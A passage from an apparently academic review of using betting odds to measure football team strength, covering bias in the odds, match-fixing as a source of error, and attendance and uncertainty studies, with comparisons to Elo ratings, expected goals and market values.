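The match-specific information in odds is a bigger problem when it includes the factor under study. Ruiz-Menárguez and Badiella (2026), in *The Impact of Formations on Football Matches Using Double Machine Learning*, estimated how formations affect results in more than 22,000 matches. They left out betting odds because odds may already reflect the choice of formation. For example, suppose a formation improves a team's expected goal difference by 0.10, and the odds already include 0.06 of this. A researcher who controls for those odds will find an effect of only 0.04.

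Leaving out the odds also has a drawback. Ruiz-Menárguez and Badiella relied on points, league position, winning streaks and participation in the Champions League, and acknowledge that their approach does not fully capture team strength. If strong teams prefer attacking formations, some of their strength may appear as an effect of the formation. Odds from a team's earlier matches are a possible compromise, because they reflect how the market rated the team but not the coach's later tactical changes. They do not help with a club that always uses the same formation.

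### Shared errors and unknown causes

Wunderlich partly attributes the accuracy of odds to the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's combined estimate to be more accurate than a typical member's. The effect is strongest when people make independent errors. He concedes that bettors' errors are not independent, because everyone can see the odds.

The loss of independence greatly limits what averaging can achieve. If the errors of n bookmakers each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

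σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of 0.8 between bookmakers' errors, averaging the odds of 40 bookmakers reduces the typical error by only about 10%, and adding more would hardly help. If bettors and bookmakers share a mistaken opinion of a club, averaging does not remove that error.

The usual reply is that bettors who spot such a mistake will exploit it until the odds are accurate. This limits large errors, but errors of a few percentage points can persist because the bookmaker's margin makes them unprofitable to exploit. Studies of popular clubs and recent form suggest errors no larger than this.

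Match results can't reveal a small bias in the odds for a single club, because detecting an error of two percentage points in its implied chance of winning would take about 2,500 matches, or more than 65 league seasons. Researchers can only test groups of similar clubs and assume that the result applies to each.

It is also hard to tell why odds are wrong or why they have changed, because bookmakers keep their methods secret. If a club's odds shorten over a month, its players may have improved, an injured striker may have returned, or its fans may be betting more. A researcher who only wants to control for strength can often ignore the cause. But a club that wants to know whether its new coach has improved the team cannot separate any improvement from the market's opinion of the coach.

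Csató and Petróczy add that football officials may find a mathematical formula more persuasive than odds that depend on market sentiment. This is a strong argument against using odds for tournament seedings, since clubs should be able to check how their official ranking is calculated.

### Comparing bookmakers, leagues and years

The favourite-longshot bias differs between bookmakers. Judging by the exponents that Goto and colleagues fitted to past results, the same gap between a favourite and an outsider looks about 8% smaller in Interwetten's odds than in Pinnacle's. A researcher who switches from Interwetten to Pinnacle halfway through a study could therefore conclude that a league has become less balanced when the teams' relative strengths haven't changed.

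Bias can differ between leagues even at the same bookmaker, as Koning and Zijm found for England and Spain. They also report that Angelini and De Angelis found a significant favourite-longshot bias in only three of eleven leagues. Some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Using one bookmaker throughout removes one source of error, and correcting each league and period separately removes more error if there are enough matches. The problem is small for a ranking within one league and season.

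### Fixed matches

Match-fixing can move odds for reasons unrelated to strength. According to Winkelmann and colleagues, the monitoring company Sportradar flagged 721 football matches as suspicious in 2024. They consider second and third divisions especially vulnerable, because wages are low but betting volumes are still high. In 2015, an Italian investigation revealed that Catania's management had five matches fixed to avoid relegation from the second division.

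Suppose people who know about such a plan bet heavily on the club, which raises its expected result from 0.50 to 0.70 in five of its 40 matches. The odds then overstate its strength by about 147 Elo points in those matches, and by about 18 points on average over the season.

A results-based rating is no safer from match-fixing. With the factor of 14 that Wunderlich and Memmert found best, five fixed wins against equal opponents add 35 points to a team's rating. If fixers hide their bets in a market so large that the odds barely move, an odds-based rating stays almost correct, while a results-based one still counts the fixed results.

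Leaving out suspicious matches only partly solves the problem. Winkelmann and colleagues note that unusual betting can also occur because players save energy in a match with little at stake.

### A worked example: uncertainty and attendance

Economists have long suggested that spectators prefer matches with uncertain results. To test this uncertainty of outcome hypothesis, researchers convert odds to probabilities, use them to measure the uncertainty of each match and compare it with attendance, controlling for factors such as ticket prices and the day of the week.

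One summary is the Theil index, which in this use is the entropy of the three probabilities:

U = −(p_H ln p_H + p_D ln p_D + p_A ln p_A).

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0 for a certain result and 1.10 when all three results are equally likely, using natural logarithms. *Measuring football fever through wearable technology* (2025), which studies fans' heart rates during the German cup final, instead measures uncertainty as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The odds gave Stuttgart a 70% chance of winning and Bielefeld 10%, with 20% for a draw. The usual formula gives these probabilities a Gini coefficient of 0.40, so the uncertainty was 0.60, compared with 1 for three equally likely results.

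The favourite-longshot bias makes unequal matches look more uncertain than they are. The next table shows this for the match with odds of 1.50, 4.20 and 7.00. The last row uses probabilities corrected for the errors that Hegarty and Whelan measured.

| Method | Home | Draw | Away | Theil index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 63.6% | 22.7% | 13.6% | 0.896 |
| Shin | 64.7% | 22.3% | 12.9% | 0.881 |
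| Measured errors | 66.6% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 0.856 |

Because of differences like these, Štrumbelj warns that the choice of method can reverse a conclusion about uncertainty. If two leagues have equally unbalanced matches but only one has biased odds, a researcher who normalises the odds would find an index of 0.896 in the league with biased odds and 0.856 in the other. The league with biased odds would then look more balanced, as if the gap between its teams were about 20 Elo points smaller.

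Within one league, the bias leaves most matches correctly ranked by uncertainty, so it is unlikely to reverse a simple correlation with attendance. It can distort results more when researchers test for a curved relationship. *They are not all the same*, a study of different sectors of a stadium, relates attendance to the home team's chance of winning and its square. If attendance peaks when the result is most uncertain, that supports the hypothesis. If attendance is lowest there, fans may be averse to disappointing defeats and so prefer matches that their team should win easily or is expected to lose.

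In Hegarty and Whelan's data, each extra point of normalised probability between 26% and 48% corresponds to about 1.05 points of true probability, and each extra point between 48% and 63% corresponds to about 1.2. Attendance that rises in a straight line with the true chance of a home win will therefore curve upwards when plotted against the normalised chance. A researcher could mistake this curve for evidence that fans dislike uncertainty. The error is only about two percentage points at 63%, so it matters most when fans' real preference for or against uncertainty is weak.

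The evidence for the uncertainty of outcome hypothesis is weak so far. *Do Sports Fans Really Value Uncertainty of Outcome?* finds that Premier League attendances fell as uncertainty rose, after allowing for full stadiums. It argues that this is because most spectators support the home team and like to see it beat a weak opponent. *Rejecting the Uncertainty of Outcome Hypothesis on Attendance Demand* (Jespersen and Pedersen, 2018) uses odds and also rejects the hypothesis in four major European leagues. *Suspense and Surprise in European Football* (2025) finds no consistent support in earlier research on attendance or television audiences, and *Stadium attendance demand in the men's UEFA Champions League* describes the link between uncertainty and attendance as limited.

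More accurate probabilities would not resolve the disagreement. Coates, Humphreys and Zhou point out that attendance may depend on three preferences, while researchers try to estimate them from only two variables, the home team's chance p and its square. In a simple version of their argument, the appeal of a match is

hp + (u − l) × p(1 − p),

where h is the fans' desire for a home win, u is their liking for uncertainty and l is their aversion to defeat. A regression can estimate h and the difference u − l, but not u and l separately. If the two are equal, uncertainty seems to have no effect even though fans care about it.

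Match odds also measure only the gap between two teams. A match between two leading clubs can have the same odds as one between two weak clubs, but it usually attracts more people. *Uncertainty of Outcome Hypothesis* (2023) argues that researchers must control for team quality or include the cube of the win probability. Ratings built from odds over a season could control for quality, since the sum of the two teams' ratings would measure quality and the difference would measure uncertainty. Even then, match odds cover only short-term uncertainty, which *Competitive balance and demand for European men's football* distinguishes from uncertainty about a season and about the long-term dominance of clubs.

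### Circular research designs

A researcher cannot use odds to measure strength and then use the same odds to check the measurement. Suppose bookmakers overrate a popular club in every match. A rating built from their odds will also overrate the club, so comparing the two will not reveal the error. An odds-based rating will probably also agree with the odds on the next match better than a results-based rating does, but this is not evidence that it measures strength more accurately.

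Wunderlich's thesis examines more than 1,000 professional matches played without spectators during the pandemic. Measured in points, home advantage fell by about a third compared with the previous ten seasons, but the fall was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The home advantage implied by the odds also fell by about a third, and this fall was highly significant (p < 0.001). The odds give a precise measure because they do not contain the luck of individual matches. However, they measure the market's belief about home advantage, which can be wrong, so Wunderlich describes the figure as the market's estimate.

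Match results can break the circle. Wheatcroft could detect overreaction because he tested the odds against later results, not against other odds.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

The main alternatives to odds are results-based Elo ratings, expected goals and the market values of squads. Elo ratings are transparent and need only a list of results, so they can be calculated for old seasons and small competitions. However, they react slowly to changes in strength and are sensitive to luck.

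Expected goals reduce the luck in finishing. *Can simple models predict football — and beat the odds?* tested a simple expected-goals model on eleven Bundesliga seasons, from 2014/15 to 2024/25. The odds were generally better calibrated, but the model earned about 10% in simulated bets at average odds, which suggests that it contained some information missing from the prices. That return is far larger than most studies find, so it needs confirmation on new matches. Expected goals also depend on the score, because a team that is ahead may stop attacking. They reflect an injury only after the team has played without that player.

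Market values can change as soon as a club signs a player, and a researcher can add them up for a particular line-up. *The wisdom of crowds and football players* (2016) used valuations from the website Transfermarkt to forecast three leagues between 2013 and 2016. The forecasts were about as good as those from Elo ratings but clearly worse than the odds. Market values leave out coaching and teamwork, and they partly reflect a player's future. A club will pay more for a promising 20-year-old than for a 33-year-old who is equally good today.

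| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling for strength in a single match | Corrected odds on that match | They include the venue and absent players |
| Estimating the effect of a tactic | Odds from earlier matches, or Elo | Odds on the match may already include the tactic |
| Measuring a club's usual strength | Rating built from a season's corrected odds | Averaging reduces the effect of one-off news |
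| Testing odds for errors about a type of club | Match results, with a club characteristic that does not come from odds | An odds-based rating would share the error |
| Seeding a tournament | Results-based Elo | Clubs can check the calculation |
| Comparing squads before a season | Market values together with odds | Past results do not include new players |
| Comparing teams across many decades | Results-based Elo | Results go back much further than odds |

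Combining measures is useful when their errors differ, but they are never fully independent. Bookmakers can see Elo ratings, expected goals and market values, and the people who value players can see results and odds. A club may therefore rank highly on all four measures because they reflect the same mistaken opinion.
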